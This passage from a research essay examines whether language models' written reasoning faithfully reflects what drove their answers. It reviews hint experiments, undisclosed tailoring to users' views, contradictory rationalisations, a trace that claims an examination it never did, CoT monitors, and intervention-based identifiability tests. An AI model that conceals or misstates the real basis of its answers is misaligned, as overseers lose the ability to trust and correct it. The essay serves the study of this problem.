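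Any of these can produce the same trace, so the experiment detects an omission without showing which one caused it. A trace that does mention the professor can still be unfaithful if it misdescribes how the opinion affected the answer.

Step 3 assumes that the hint caused the switch, but models sometimes change their answers by chance. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full account of OpenAI's monitoring tests, give an example. Without a hint, a model guesses among four options and picks the hinted one 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks the hinted option 85% of the time. An observer who sees only the two rates can work out that the hint accounts for at least

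$$\frac{0.85 - 0.25}{0.85} \approx 71\%$$

of the hinted answers. The true share is 0.80/0.85, or 94%, and nothing in the two rates shows which runs those are. Guan and colleagues therefore check whether a monitor flags at least the minimum share of runs, without trying to label each run.

### How often traces mention the hint

Turpin and colleagues applied this kind of test to chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They compared similar questions that differed in a biasing feature, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. According to the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the feature affected the answers but did not appear in any of the traces.

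*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models with six types of hint. According to its main figures, as reported in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space probably doesn't explain the omissions.

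Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs. A Claude model judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint, and the share that did ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses for each token explained almost none of the variation between models.

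Young also scored the same runs with a second classifier, which often gave very different results:

| Hint | What the prompt contains | Claude judge | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that the model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | An expert professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags that contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
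| Grader | The answer an automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical information | An answer obtained through unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The Claude judge detected acknowledgment in 69.7% of all runs, and the second classifier detected it in 82.6%. The choice of classifier also changes the models' ranking, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the second classifier and seventh under the Claude judge.

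Much of the disagreement probably comes from the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it. The second classifier first searches for phrases such as "professor believes" and accepts any trace that contains one. Only the remaining traces go to a panel of three language models. The Claude judge had to decide in every case whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. For example, a trace might begin "The professor thinks it's Saturn, but let me work it out" and then argue from rotation times. Its network has a node for the professor's opinion but no link from that node to the conclusion. The phrase search would accept this trace, although the network still misstates the basis for the answer. The Claude judge's stricter question is therefore better for recovering reasons. The difference between mention and reliance can't explain every row, since the Claude judge accepted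 more traces than the second classifier on metadata hints.

The choice of judge also matters when comparing studies. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were more explicit, which may account for part of the difference. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication that used an automated research system developed at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, also found a rate much higher than 39% for this model. But when an older model, Claude 3 Opus, judged the same transcripts, the rate was close to Chen and colleagues' figure.

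Few studies check their judges against human labels. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) did so in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, and their judge agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. Agreement was high only because most traces didn't mention the hint. The judge's precision was 36% and its recall was 31%, so it missed more than two thirds of the traces that did mention the hint. With judges this unreliable, a comparison between two kinds of hint in one study is more informative than any single acknowledgment rate.

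### Newer models and system cards

In several system cards, the documents that accompany new models, Anthropic describes hint tests as uninformative because recent Claude models seldom follow the hints. In one card, it states that it has no viable dedicated test of faithful reasoning. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes these cards and reports a replication in which all ten Claude models tested still followed hints, though less often when the hint was wrong. The paper predicts that Anthropic will correct the cards.

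The replication also found that all 30 models it tested, from several developers, were less likely to acknowledge a correct hint than an incorrect one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of these models may have solved the problem on the second attempt without using the hint. When the replication excluded questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without help, the median gap fell to 19 points.

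A likely reason for the remaining gap is that there is usually a good argument for a right answer, so the model can give that argument without mentioning the hint. If so, omissions are most common when the stated network is most likely to pass a logic check.

For many of the newest models, the replication had only summaries of the reasoning. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often, and their summaries rarely mentioned the hints, though the summarizer may have omitted some mentions.

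### What the answer omits

A network built from answers alone can miss influences that the trace states. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched the traces and the answers separately for keywords in 10,506 runs where the model gave the hinted wrong answer.

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
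| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, was an extreme case, with hint-related words in 93.0% of its traces but in none of its 819 answers. At the other end, Qwen3.5-27B repeated most of its acknowledgments in the answer.

If an observer drew a network from each of those 819 answers, the hint would be missing from all of them, so merging the networks wouldn't recover it. Outsiders are in much the same position with a closed model whose trace is hidden.

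The keyword search somewhat exaggerates the gap. Its lists include ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which are more likely to appear by chance in a long trace than in a short answer. However, the stricter Claude judge also found acknowledgment in 84.9% of GPT-OSS-120B's runs, so most of the keyword matches in that model's traces were probably genuine.

Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment in their answers, perhaps because of how developers trained them. The answer format may instead explain many cases, since the prompt told the models to select exactly one option, and a single-letter answer contains no reasons.

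### Cues outside the user's message

In ordinary use, an influence may come from an email or document that the model retrieves. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a cue's location affects what appears in the trace, using preferences as cues. In one scenario, the model receives a question about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's political views. The evidence appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search through the user's email. It is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material from which the model has to infer them.

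A trace counted as acknowledging the cue only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. In all 15 open-weight models, traces acknowledged the cue less often when it came from a tool, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. Moving the cue from the user's message to a tool result lowered the rate by 77 percentage points for one OLMo model, but by only 8 points for GLM 5.2.

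Gema and colleagues also calculated how often an answer matched the preference without its trace recording the decision. This share is $f(1 - v)$, where $f$ is the share of answers that match and $v$ is the share of matching answers whose traces record the decision. This share was higher for tool results in every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

Some of these matches may be coincidences. Each scenario has two sides, and the study includes cues for both, so a model that always took the same side would match the cue half the time. Between 43% and 58% of answers matched, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by using only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue, but one run without the cue can't rule out a leaning. If cues from tools affect answers less, more of the matches will be coincidental, and in those cases the model will have made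 no decision to follow the cue that its reasoning could record. The size of the hidden influence is therefore uncertain, although the drop in recorded decisions is consistent across models.

Asking models for better records did not reliably help. When a system prompt told them to attribute each piece of information to its source, the gap in unrecorded tailoring between tool results and user messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of those seven, it narrowed mainly because unrecorded tailoring to cues in the user's message became more common.

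When written reasoning leaves out an influence, the justification network is usually missing a premise such as "the user prefers this side". That preference may have determined which arguments the model presented, even if each argument is sound.

### Contradictions that nobody planted

Models also leave out influences when nobody has added a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of questions that differ only in the order of the things compared. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model wrote that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere, and answered no. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the same reasoning should have led to yes,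 but the model wrote that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents, and answered no again. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs and to the second in 126 of 200.

Each trace gives a coherent network on its own. The contradiction appears only when an observer puts the two networks together, since one relies on comparing hemispheres and the other contains the claim that such a comparison makes no sense. For this test, the observer needs only the outputs and doesn't have to guess what the hidden influence is.

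Arcuschin and colleagues tested 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general leaning toward yes or no on that type of question. The share of pairs counted as unfaithful was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, the highest rate, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget, the lowest. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous, so ambiguous wording could account for the lowest rates but not the highest.

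A leaning toward "no" can explain a model's answers without being a reason for them, as Jessie's brain lesion does for hers. It can't be a missing premise because it isn't a claim. Arcuschin and colleagues think the leaning often comes first and the stated reasons are added afterwards to justify it.

Another possible explanation is that reversing a question leads the model to recall different facts. In many pairs the facts did change, for example when a model gave one film two different release dates. But in a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, the model switched arguments without changing facts in this way, which differences in recall can't explain. Tests on activations also found traces of the leaning before the reasoning began.

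*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) defines post-hoc reasoning as reasoning produced after the conclusion is established, and notes that such reasoning is not necessarily unfaithful. A model could settle on an answer internally and then write down the considerations that led to it. The reversed questions are stronger evidence of a problem because the written considerations change while the answer stays the same.

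Arcuschin and colleagues found a different fault in written solutions to mathematics problems. One problem was to find all positive integers $n$ for which the equation $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking off, tried one set of numbers for $n = 2$ and found that it failed. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any $n \geq 2$. Its final answer, $n = 1$, was correct.

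The network contains a plainly invalid link from one failed example to a general conclusion. Arcuschin and colleagues count such steps as unfaithful partly because strong models label them illogical when asked about them separately. That seems too quick, because a model can label an inference illogical and still have made it, in which case the trace accurately records bad reasoning. The trace also includes a claim of a careful examination but no examination, which is more suspicious. The examination either took place in the activations or never happened.

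### Is an omission unfaithful?

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that traces are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They recommend testing whether a trace is faithful before relying on it as an explanation, but still using traces for communication and monitoring.

Zaman and Srivastava object to treating every omitted hint as evidence of unfaithfulness. A model's computation is spread across many components, so a readable text has to compress it and may omit one influence while describing others correctly. Such a text is incomplete rather than unfaithful. They support this view with three kinds of evidence.

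First, many traces that fail the hint test pass other tests. Zaman and Srivastava replaced the whole trace with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. In many settings, the answer changed for more than 20% of the traces that had omitted the hint, and in one setting for 60%. These traces clearly affected the answer, but as with a single step, the effect may come from the extra computation rather than from any particular justification.

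Second, a model that omits a hint in one run may mention it in another. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 samples per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ traces would mention the hint. With 16 traces and a hint from a professor, this chance approached 90% for one small Gemma model, but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. Extra samples made little difference for any of the three models when the hint was in metadata or in a pattern of black squares.

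They regard the steady rise with $k$ as a sign of incompleteness, but the measure rises with $k$ whenever mentions are possible at all. If each trace has an independent 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is

$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 81\%$$

The result would be the same whether the other 90% of traces were incomplete or thoroughly misleading. The difference between types of hint is better evidence, because it suggests that models can readily put some influences into words but not others.

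Whichever interpretation is right, someone who collects many traces can sometimes recover a premise that most of them omit, provided they keep rare premises when merging the traces.

The third argument is the strongest. Zaman and Srivastava measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the trace, even when the trace never mentions the hint. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given question $x$ and trace $c$. Let $x_h$ be the question with the hint, and $c_h$ the trace the model writes after seeing it. Then, averaging over questions,

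$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

In the planets example, suppose the probability of answering Saturn is 0.10 with the original question and trace (all numbers here are invented). Adding the professor but keeping the original trace raises it to 0.35, a direct effect of 0.25. Leaving the professor out but using the trace about rotation times raises it to 0.50, an indirect effect of 0.40.

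With professor hints, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. It was sometimes larger than the direct effect and sometimes smaller. With metadata hints, the direct effect was generally larger, which is consistent with a model that takes the answer from the metadata and then writes an argument for it. The reasoning model Qwen-3-32B was an exception, because its traces made the hinted answer less likely when the hint was in metadata. The experiment resembles the one in which Macar and colleagues pasted traces under questions without the hint, and supports the same conclusion.

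These results are consistent with the hint affecting which claims the model writes, and those claims then affecting the answer. If so, the links in the stated network can be partly right, but the network omits the professor's influence on the choice of premises. Adding the professor's opinion as another premise for Saturn would put that influence in the wrong place.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omitted hint doesn't make the rest of a trace irrelevant. But calling the trace incomplete doesn't make the omission less serious for someone who needs to know what the answer was based on, because in these experiments the omitted hint changed the answer.

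### Detecting an influence without a full explanation

An incomplete trace may still reveal what the model did. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025) points out that the usual hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a software change note that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR paired the clues with mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. The problems had whole-number answers, so a correct answer was very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

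METR counted a trace as faithful in a relaxed sense if it either mentioned the clue or showed the main steps of working it out. For example, if the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a trace might claim that the instruction to multiply 8 by 2 came in a dream, calculate 16, and later add 7 to get 23. The trace shows the full calculation, so its justification network has a false premise about where the numbers came from, but the links after it are sound. Among 21,272 runs with clues too hard to use without a trace, METR found only three that plausibly failed this relaxed test.

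METR also had a language model judge, without seeing the clue, whether each trace came from solving the problem or from using a clue. The model correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It was almost as accurate on clues so simple that the traces often didn't mention them.

One likely reason is that a missing justification is easy to see when the problem is hard mathematics. If a trace fails to solve the problem and then gives 4,056 as the answer, nothing in the network adequately supports that answer. On a multiple-choice question, a model can write a plausible argument for Saturn as easily as for Jupiter, so a missing justification is harder to see.

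Gema and colleagues' results suggest the same difficulty arises with matters of opinion. They asked a monitor to score how far each answer was tailored to the user's preference. The monitor scored a tailored answer higher than an untailored one about 71–73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reading the trace as well as the answer added only one or two percentage points for cues in the user's message and had no detectable benefit for cues from tools.

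False alarms also matter when the behavior is rare. If one run in 1,000 used a clue and METR's detector performed as it did in the test, it would raise about 38 false alarms for each clue it caught. That may be acceptable if a person can review the flagged runs, but a flag alone would be weak evidence that a particular run used a clue.

Guan and colleagues separate this practical aim from faithfulness. They call a model monitorable to the extent that a monitor can accurately predict a specified property of its behavior, such as whether it cheated. A faithful trace in French would be useless to a monitor that can't read French. Conversely, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace omits a step, but any monitor that can supply it can follow the calculation.

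OpenAI has added results from these tests to the system cards for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and has committed to reporting them for future reasoning models as long as trace monitoring remains important to its safety strategy. The main score multiplies the share of relevant cases that the monitor catches by the share of other cases that it correctly clears, with an adjustment for hint tests. A monitor that guessed at random would score 0.25. A high score shows only that a monitor can detect a chosen behavior, so the traces may still leave out many premises.

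One group of these tests comes closer to recovering reasons. Guan and colleagues had experts list every known way to solve certain mathematics and physics problems whose answers are hard to guess. For a question about the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, the experts listed three: the invariance of the spacetime interval, the Lorentz factor, and time dilation together with hyperbolic identities. This is a small justification network with three justifications for one conclusion. A model that gives the right speed has almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor checks whether the trace sets out at least one. But a model could reach the speed by one route, write out another, and still pass.

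## When different bases produce the same outputs

Suppose one model concludes that the library is closed because of the holiday, and another because it is Monday, but both write out all four premises followed by "so the library is closed". Even a perfect extractor would draw the same network for both.

Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. Let $P_\theta$ be the pattern of observations that a candidate explanation $\theta$ would produce. The candidates are identifiable if

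$$\theta \neq \theta' \implies P_\theta \neq P_{\theta'}$$

In words, different explanations always produce different observations. If two explanations produce the same observations, collecting more of them won't help.

Random variation is a separate problem, and more data reduces it. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) studied detectors, which are programs that judge whether a trace is faithful, and found that over 80% of the instability in the verdicts came from differences between random seeds. Combining four seeds brought ordinary detectors almost level with one designed to be stable. But no amount of averaging would distinguish the two models of the library.

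### One list, several procedures

Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Nobody can tell from the list how a program calculated it. The program described earlier multiplies pairs of numbers and adds the products. Another could multiply the last number by a factor that depends only on its position (3 for the step from 14 to 42). A third could store the whole list and copy out the next entry.

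Running these programs a million times would not separate them, but editing the list before the last step does:

| List before the last step | Adds products | Multiplies the last number | Copies a stored list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 (unedited) | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 1, 1, 2, 6, 14 | 44 | 42 | 42 |
| 1, 1, 2, 5, 15 | 44 | 45 | 42 |

Levy and colleagues also describe two programs. One calculates two numbers at a time and writes only the second. The other writes in code, adding 10 to every number it writes and subtracting 10 from every number it reads, so its list is 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. At the end it subtracts 10 from 52 and reports 42.

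A reader would soon notice this code, because the usual sum of products for 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 is 1,002, not 52. A code would be much harder to notice if its plain reading also made sense. Levy and colleagues suggest that "I need to reconsider this approach" might serve a function in a model's computation unrelated to reconsidering. Edits can test this possibility. If changing 16 students to 12 in the dance-class problem changes the answer from 60% to 45%, the model is probably using the number in its ordinary sense.

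### Two sufficient pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contains a small proof that interventions can settle a question that observation leaves open. A system receives an input $X$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Two internal parts copy the input, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B$$

An observer wants to know whether part A, part B, both, or neither produces the output. Each of these four explanations treats any part it leaves out as fixed at 0.

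| | $X=1$ | $X=0$ | $X=0$, A set to 1 | $X=0$, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual output | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither part | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both parts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Observation without intervention covers only the first two columns. It rules out "neither part", which is wrong whenever $X$ is 1, but the other three explanations predict every output in those columns correctly. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't single one out, because "A alone" and "B alone" are equally simple, and swapping the names A and B leaves the system unchanged. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 rules out "B alone", and the same test on B rules out "A alone", which leaves only "both parts".

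*From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) gives a similar proof for models that route each input to one of $K$ specialized components, called experts. It compares a model whose experts compute the output with one in which a shared component computes it and the experts contribute nothing. Both models produce the same outputs, and in both the router always picks the appropriate expert. If an observer forces a randomly chosen route instead, the first model performs the forced expert's operation. The second model's output doesn't change, so it matches the forced route only $1/K$ of the time on average. The route label in the second model resembles a stated reason that always fits the answer but has no effect on it.

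### Deleting premises from the library argument

An observer can treat the library argument the same way, by deleting premises and having the model write its conclusion again. The holiday justification consists of C1 and C2, and the Monday justification consists of C3 and C4. Suppose that whenever at least one of these pairs is complete, the model concludes that the library is closed.

Deleting any single premise leaves the other pair complete, so the conclusion never changes. An observer who stopped there might decide that none of the premises mattered. There are six ways to delete two:

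| Deleted | Remaining | Does the model still conclude C? |
|---|---|---|
| C1, C2 | C3, C4 | Yes |
| C3, C4 | C1, C2 | Yes |
| C1, C3 | C2, C4 | No |
| C1, C4 | C2, C3 | No |
| C2, C3 | C1, C4 | No |
| C2, C4 | C1, C3 | No |

The conclusion disappears in the four cases where one premise is deleted from each justification. Of the 114 sets of justifications that look the same when drawn with plain arrows, only the original fits all six results, provided that deleting a premise never adds support.

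Single deletions can be seriously misleading. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. When GPT-5.4 classified reviews as positive or negative, only 0.1% of removals changed its answer, and they call such reasoning decorative. They recognize that a model with several routes, each sufficient for the answer, would give the same result, but argue that this is implausible. They reason that if there are $k$ routes, removing a step disrupts at most $1/k$ of them, so at most $1/k$ of removals should change the answer. They conclude that GPT-5.4 would need at least 1,000 routes.

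The library argument is a counterexample, since it has only two routes and no single deletion changes the conclusion. Disrupting half the routes doesn't change the conclusion if the other half is enough to support it. The inequality also sets a maximum for $k$ when the argument needs a minimum, and two routes are well within a maximum of 1,000. GPT-5.4's reasoning may still be decorative, but this argument doesn't show it.

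Overdetermination is easier to suspect in another case. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of grade-school mathematics problems when told to answer directly and 96% when it reasoned first, yet removing a single sentence from its reasoning changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. The trace as a whole seems to matter a great deal, even though hardly any single sentence does. Several sentences may each contain enough information, or the model may work out the missing part again.

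Deleting pairs of sentences would help to distinguish these cases, but it takes a lot of computation. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, which gives 10,296 pairs. With 100 continuations for each pair, one trace would require more than a million continuations.

### What the deletion test assumes

The neat pattern in the library table depends on several assumptions:

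- The model can't restore a deleted premise from the prompt, from memory or from another step.
- Deleting a premise removes only its content, and not also some tokens that the model needed for computation.
- The model continues from the shortened trace as it would from one it had written itself.
- The observer collects enough samples to tell a real change from chance.

The first assumption often fails. Suppose the model can supply both closing rules itself, so that deleting C2 or C4 has no effect. The conclusion then survives five of the six pair deletions and disappears only when C1 and C3 are both missing. The observer would infer that "today is a public holiday" and "today is Monday" are each enough alone. That is correct about what the text must provide, but the inferred network omits the two rules the model supplied. If the model can supply all four premises, no deletion will change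 the conclusion, and the results will look the same as if the model had not used the trace.

A model may be able to restore a premise deleted from its trace by using the prompt or its memory. Deleting the premise from the prompt too removes the first source. Using invented facts, such as the rules of a fictional library, makes the model less likely to restore the premise from memory.

### A justification held in reserve

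Even if every assumption holds, the model may have used both justifications, or it may have used only the holiday and would have relied on Monday if there had been no holiday. Both possibilities fit all six results.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates genuine overdetermination with a table that has four legs at the corners and one in the center. Either the four or the one would hold it up. If the center leg is slightly too short, it bears no weight until someone removes the others, but the table still stands after the same removals as before. Swain, whose theory counts backup reasons as part of a belief's basis, calls a reason like the short leg a pseudo-overdeterminant.

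The same problem arises in the study of causation. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) discusses two standard examples. In one, lightning and an arsonist's match both start a forest fire, and either would have been enough. In the other, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so otherwise. In both examples, removing either event alone leaves the outcome unchanged, and removing both prevents it. Yet most people would say that the lightning and the match both caused the fire, while only Suzy's throw broke the bottle.

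A model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke can't express this difference. *Causes and Explanations* adds variables for whether each rock hit the bottle, and *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) writes out the equations. They carry over to the library. Let $H$ be 1 if the holiday pair is complete and $M$ be 1 if the Monday pair is complete. Let $U_H$ and $U_M$ record whether the model actually uses each pair. If it uses every pair it has, then

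$$U_H = H, \qquad U_M = M, \qquad C = U_H \lor U_M$$

If it holds Monday in reserve, then

$$U_H = H, \qquad U_M = M \land \lnot U_H, \qquad C = U_H \lor U_M$$

| $H$ | $M$ | $C$, both used | $C$, Monday in reserve | $U_M$, both used | $U_M$, Monday in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The conclusion is the same in every row. The only difference is the value of $U_M$ in the top row, which describes the unedited run. Deletions can't reveal this difference because each one creates a different run.

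The same gap exists in the system with two copies of $X$. "Both parts" was the only explanation left because none of the four included a backup part. If B affected the output only when A was 0, the results in that table would be the same. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that new tests can only shrink the set of explanations that fit, but that restricting the candidates in advance is an assumption rather than a finding.

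Mohammad and colleagues prove the general limit as a theorem about detectors that see only a model's responses to a fixed family of interventions. If a model that uses its trace and a model that doesn't would respond identically to all of them, the detector must give both the same score, because a function can't return different values for the same input. A better detector or more data of the same kind can't help in that case, though other interventions or internal measurements might. The theorem doesn't show how often real models match so exactly.

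One such intervention makes the two justifications lead to different answers. The observer could change the rules so that the library closes at noon on public holidays and at three on Mondays, then ask when it closes today. If the model nearly always answers "noon", the holiday rule takes priority in the edited run. But the conflict may cause the model to compare the rules, which was unnecessary when they agreed.

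Small changes in probability can also provide evidence. Suppose the model concludes "closed" 99% of the time with all four premises and 95% of the time without the Monday pair. Removing a justification the model did not use should not lower the figure, so the Monday pair probably contributed to some of the original runs, as long as replacing it with neutral text of the same length causes the same drop. If the figure stays at 99%, the result is inconclusive, because the model could have used both pairs even though the holiday pair alone was enough to reach 99%.

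### Chain or common cause

The same questions arise for the trace as a whole. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, distinguish four patterns:

- In a chain, the question leads to the reasoning, and the reasoning leads to the answer.
- With a common cause, the question leads separately to the reasoning and the answer, so the reasoning only explains an answer that the model would have given anyway.
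- In a mixture, which they call full connection, the question affects the answer both directly and through the reasoning.
- In isolation, neither of their tests changes the answer, which they interpret as memorization.

To tell these apart, they first replace the written reasoning with random reasoning while keeping the question the same. They then restore the reasoning and add "I think the answer is…" to the question, followed by a wrong answer. A significant loss of accuracy in the first test counts as an effect of the reasoning, and a significant loss in the second counts as a direct effect of the question. Four results illustrate the patterns:

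| Model and task | Accuracy, unchanged | Random reasoning | Wrong suggestion | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, multiplication | 81.6% | 4.0% | 84.8% | Chain |
| GPT-4, addition | 99.8% | 99.4% | 82.6% | Common cause |
| DeepSeek-R1, addition | 99.6% | 27.8% | 97.8% | Mixture |
| GPT-4, word problems | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% | Isolation |

Ordinary language models showed a chain in nine of 30 combinations of model and task (30%) and a common cause in six. Reasoning models showed a chain in 19 of 30 (63%) and a common cause in one.

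This is useful evidence that reasoning models' answers depend more on what they write, but the categories are cruder than their names suggest. DeepSeek-R1 is classified as a mixture on addition because of a drop of 1.8 percentage points, but as a chain on multiplication because a drop of 0.8 points was not significant. The second test covers only one kind of direct influence, a user's wrong suggestion. Because the results describe whole sets of questions, a mixture may mean that both routes affect each answer, or that some answers depend on the reasoning and others don't.

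Backup routes also complicate the results. DeepSeek-R1 writes a trace and then a shorter set of steps in its reply, and Fu and colleagues replaced one or the other. With random steps in the reply, the model still got 65.2% of the multiplications right, compared with 99% normally, but it could still use the original trace. With a random trace, accuracy barely changed on any task, but the correct steps were still in the reply. An observer would have to replace both at once to find out whether each can stand in for the other, just as the library test requires deleting premises from both justifications. Isolation is ambiguous for a similar reason, since GPT-4 might have solved the word problems again from the question instead of remembering the answers.

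Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set three requirements for a faithful reasoning trace. The trace should contain enough information to determine the answer, the prompt should add almost no information about the answer once the trace is known, and changing the trace should change the answer. They note that transcripts alone can't establish the third.

Access to a model's internals doesn't always solve the problem. Jia and colleagues compared two open-weight models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of its traces and a DeepSeek model in 54.3%. One measure of dependence on the trace was how far the answer probabilities moved when the model's access to the trace was blocked. This measure ranked the models in the wrong order. This may be because the hint was still in the prompt, so a model that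 had used its trace could use the prompt instead.

### Reporting every network that fits

When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. For the library, the deletion results leave at least three:

- The model used both justifications.
- It used the holiday and held Monday in reserve.
- It used Monday and held the holiday in reserve.

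The set of explanations still settles some questions. All three predict that if the library starts opening on Mondays, the model will still conclude that it is closed today, and that the conclusion will disappear if today is neither a holiday nor a Monday. They differ only in which justifications contributed in the original run.

A real trace may have too many compatible networks to list individually. A report can stay manageable by listing the justifications that appear in every compatible network, then those that appear in only some, together with the assumptions that excluded the rest. Scientists routinely prefer the simplest theory that fits, which is reasonable when one candidate really is simpler, but simplicity doesn't help choose between the holiday and Monday. Always picking the smallest network would also systematically delete backup reasons.

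The size of the set depends on the observer's access:

| Level of access | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Procedures that could not have produced this answer | Whether any stated reason had an effect |
| Answer plus trace | Later sentences as influences on a conclusion the model had already written | Whether earlier sentences influenced it |
| Many samples | The idea that the model must write a given premise to reach the conclusion, if it sometimes reaches it without that premise | Which reasons it relied on in each run |
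| Changed prompts or edited traces | A single justification as the only route, or a need for all the premises at once | Whether the model used a second justification or held it in reserve, and whether it restored deleted premises |
| Token probabilities | A completely idle justification, if deleting it shifts the probabilities and neutral text in its place does too | Whether a justification was idle, if deleting it shifts nothing |
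| Activations | Some internal routes, if researchers can locate and change them | Other internal routes that could have produced the same result |

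## Comparing the written reasoning with the model's activations

Two models that write the same trace for different reasons should still differ somewhere in their activations, so researchers can sometimes use activations to choose between explanations that fit the same outputs. Some researchers train a simple program, called a probe, to read a particular kind of information from the activations. Others change the activations and observe the output, which is better evidence that the model uses the information.

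### Reading a proof from the activations

Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, used probes to look for whole networks. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop.) Their main test used ProofWriter, whose logic problems come with proofs. One problem includes the fact that Fiona is cold and rules such as "If someone is cold then they are green", and asks whether Fiona is nice. The proof goes through these properties in turn:

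$$\text{cold} \to \text{green} \to \text{young} \to \text{smart} \to \text{red} \to \text{nice}$$

Being green is also a direct premise for being smart and for being nice, because two of the rules require it.

The probes predict depth, distance and adjacency. Depth is a statement's position in the proof, from 0 for "cold" to 5 for "nice". Distance is the number of steps in the longest path between two statements, which is 4 from "green" to "nice". Two statements are adjacent if an arrow joins them directly, as with "green" and "nice".

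Zhong and colleagues give the model the facts and rules, followed by one statement from the proof. They average the activations for that statement in one layer, which gives a list of numbers $z_v$. Each probe is a weighted sum:

$$\text{depth}(v) = w_1 \cdot z_v$$

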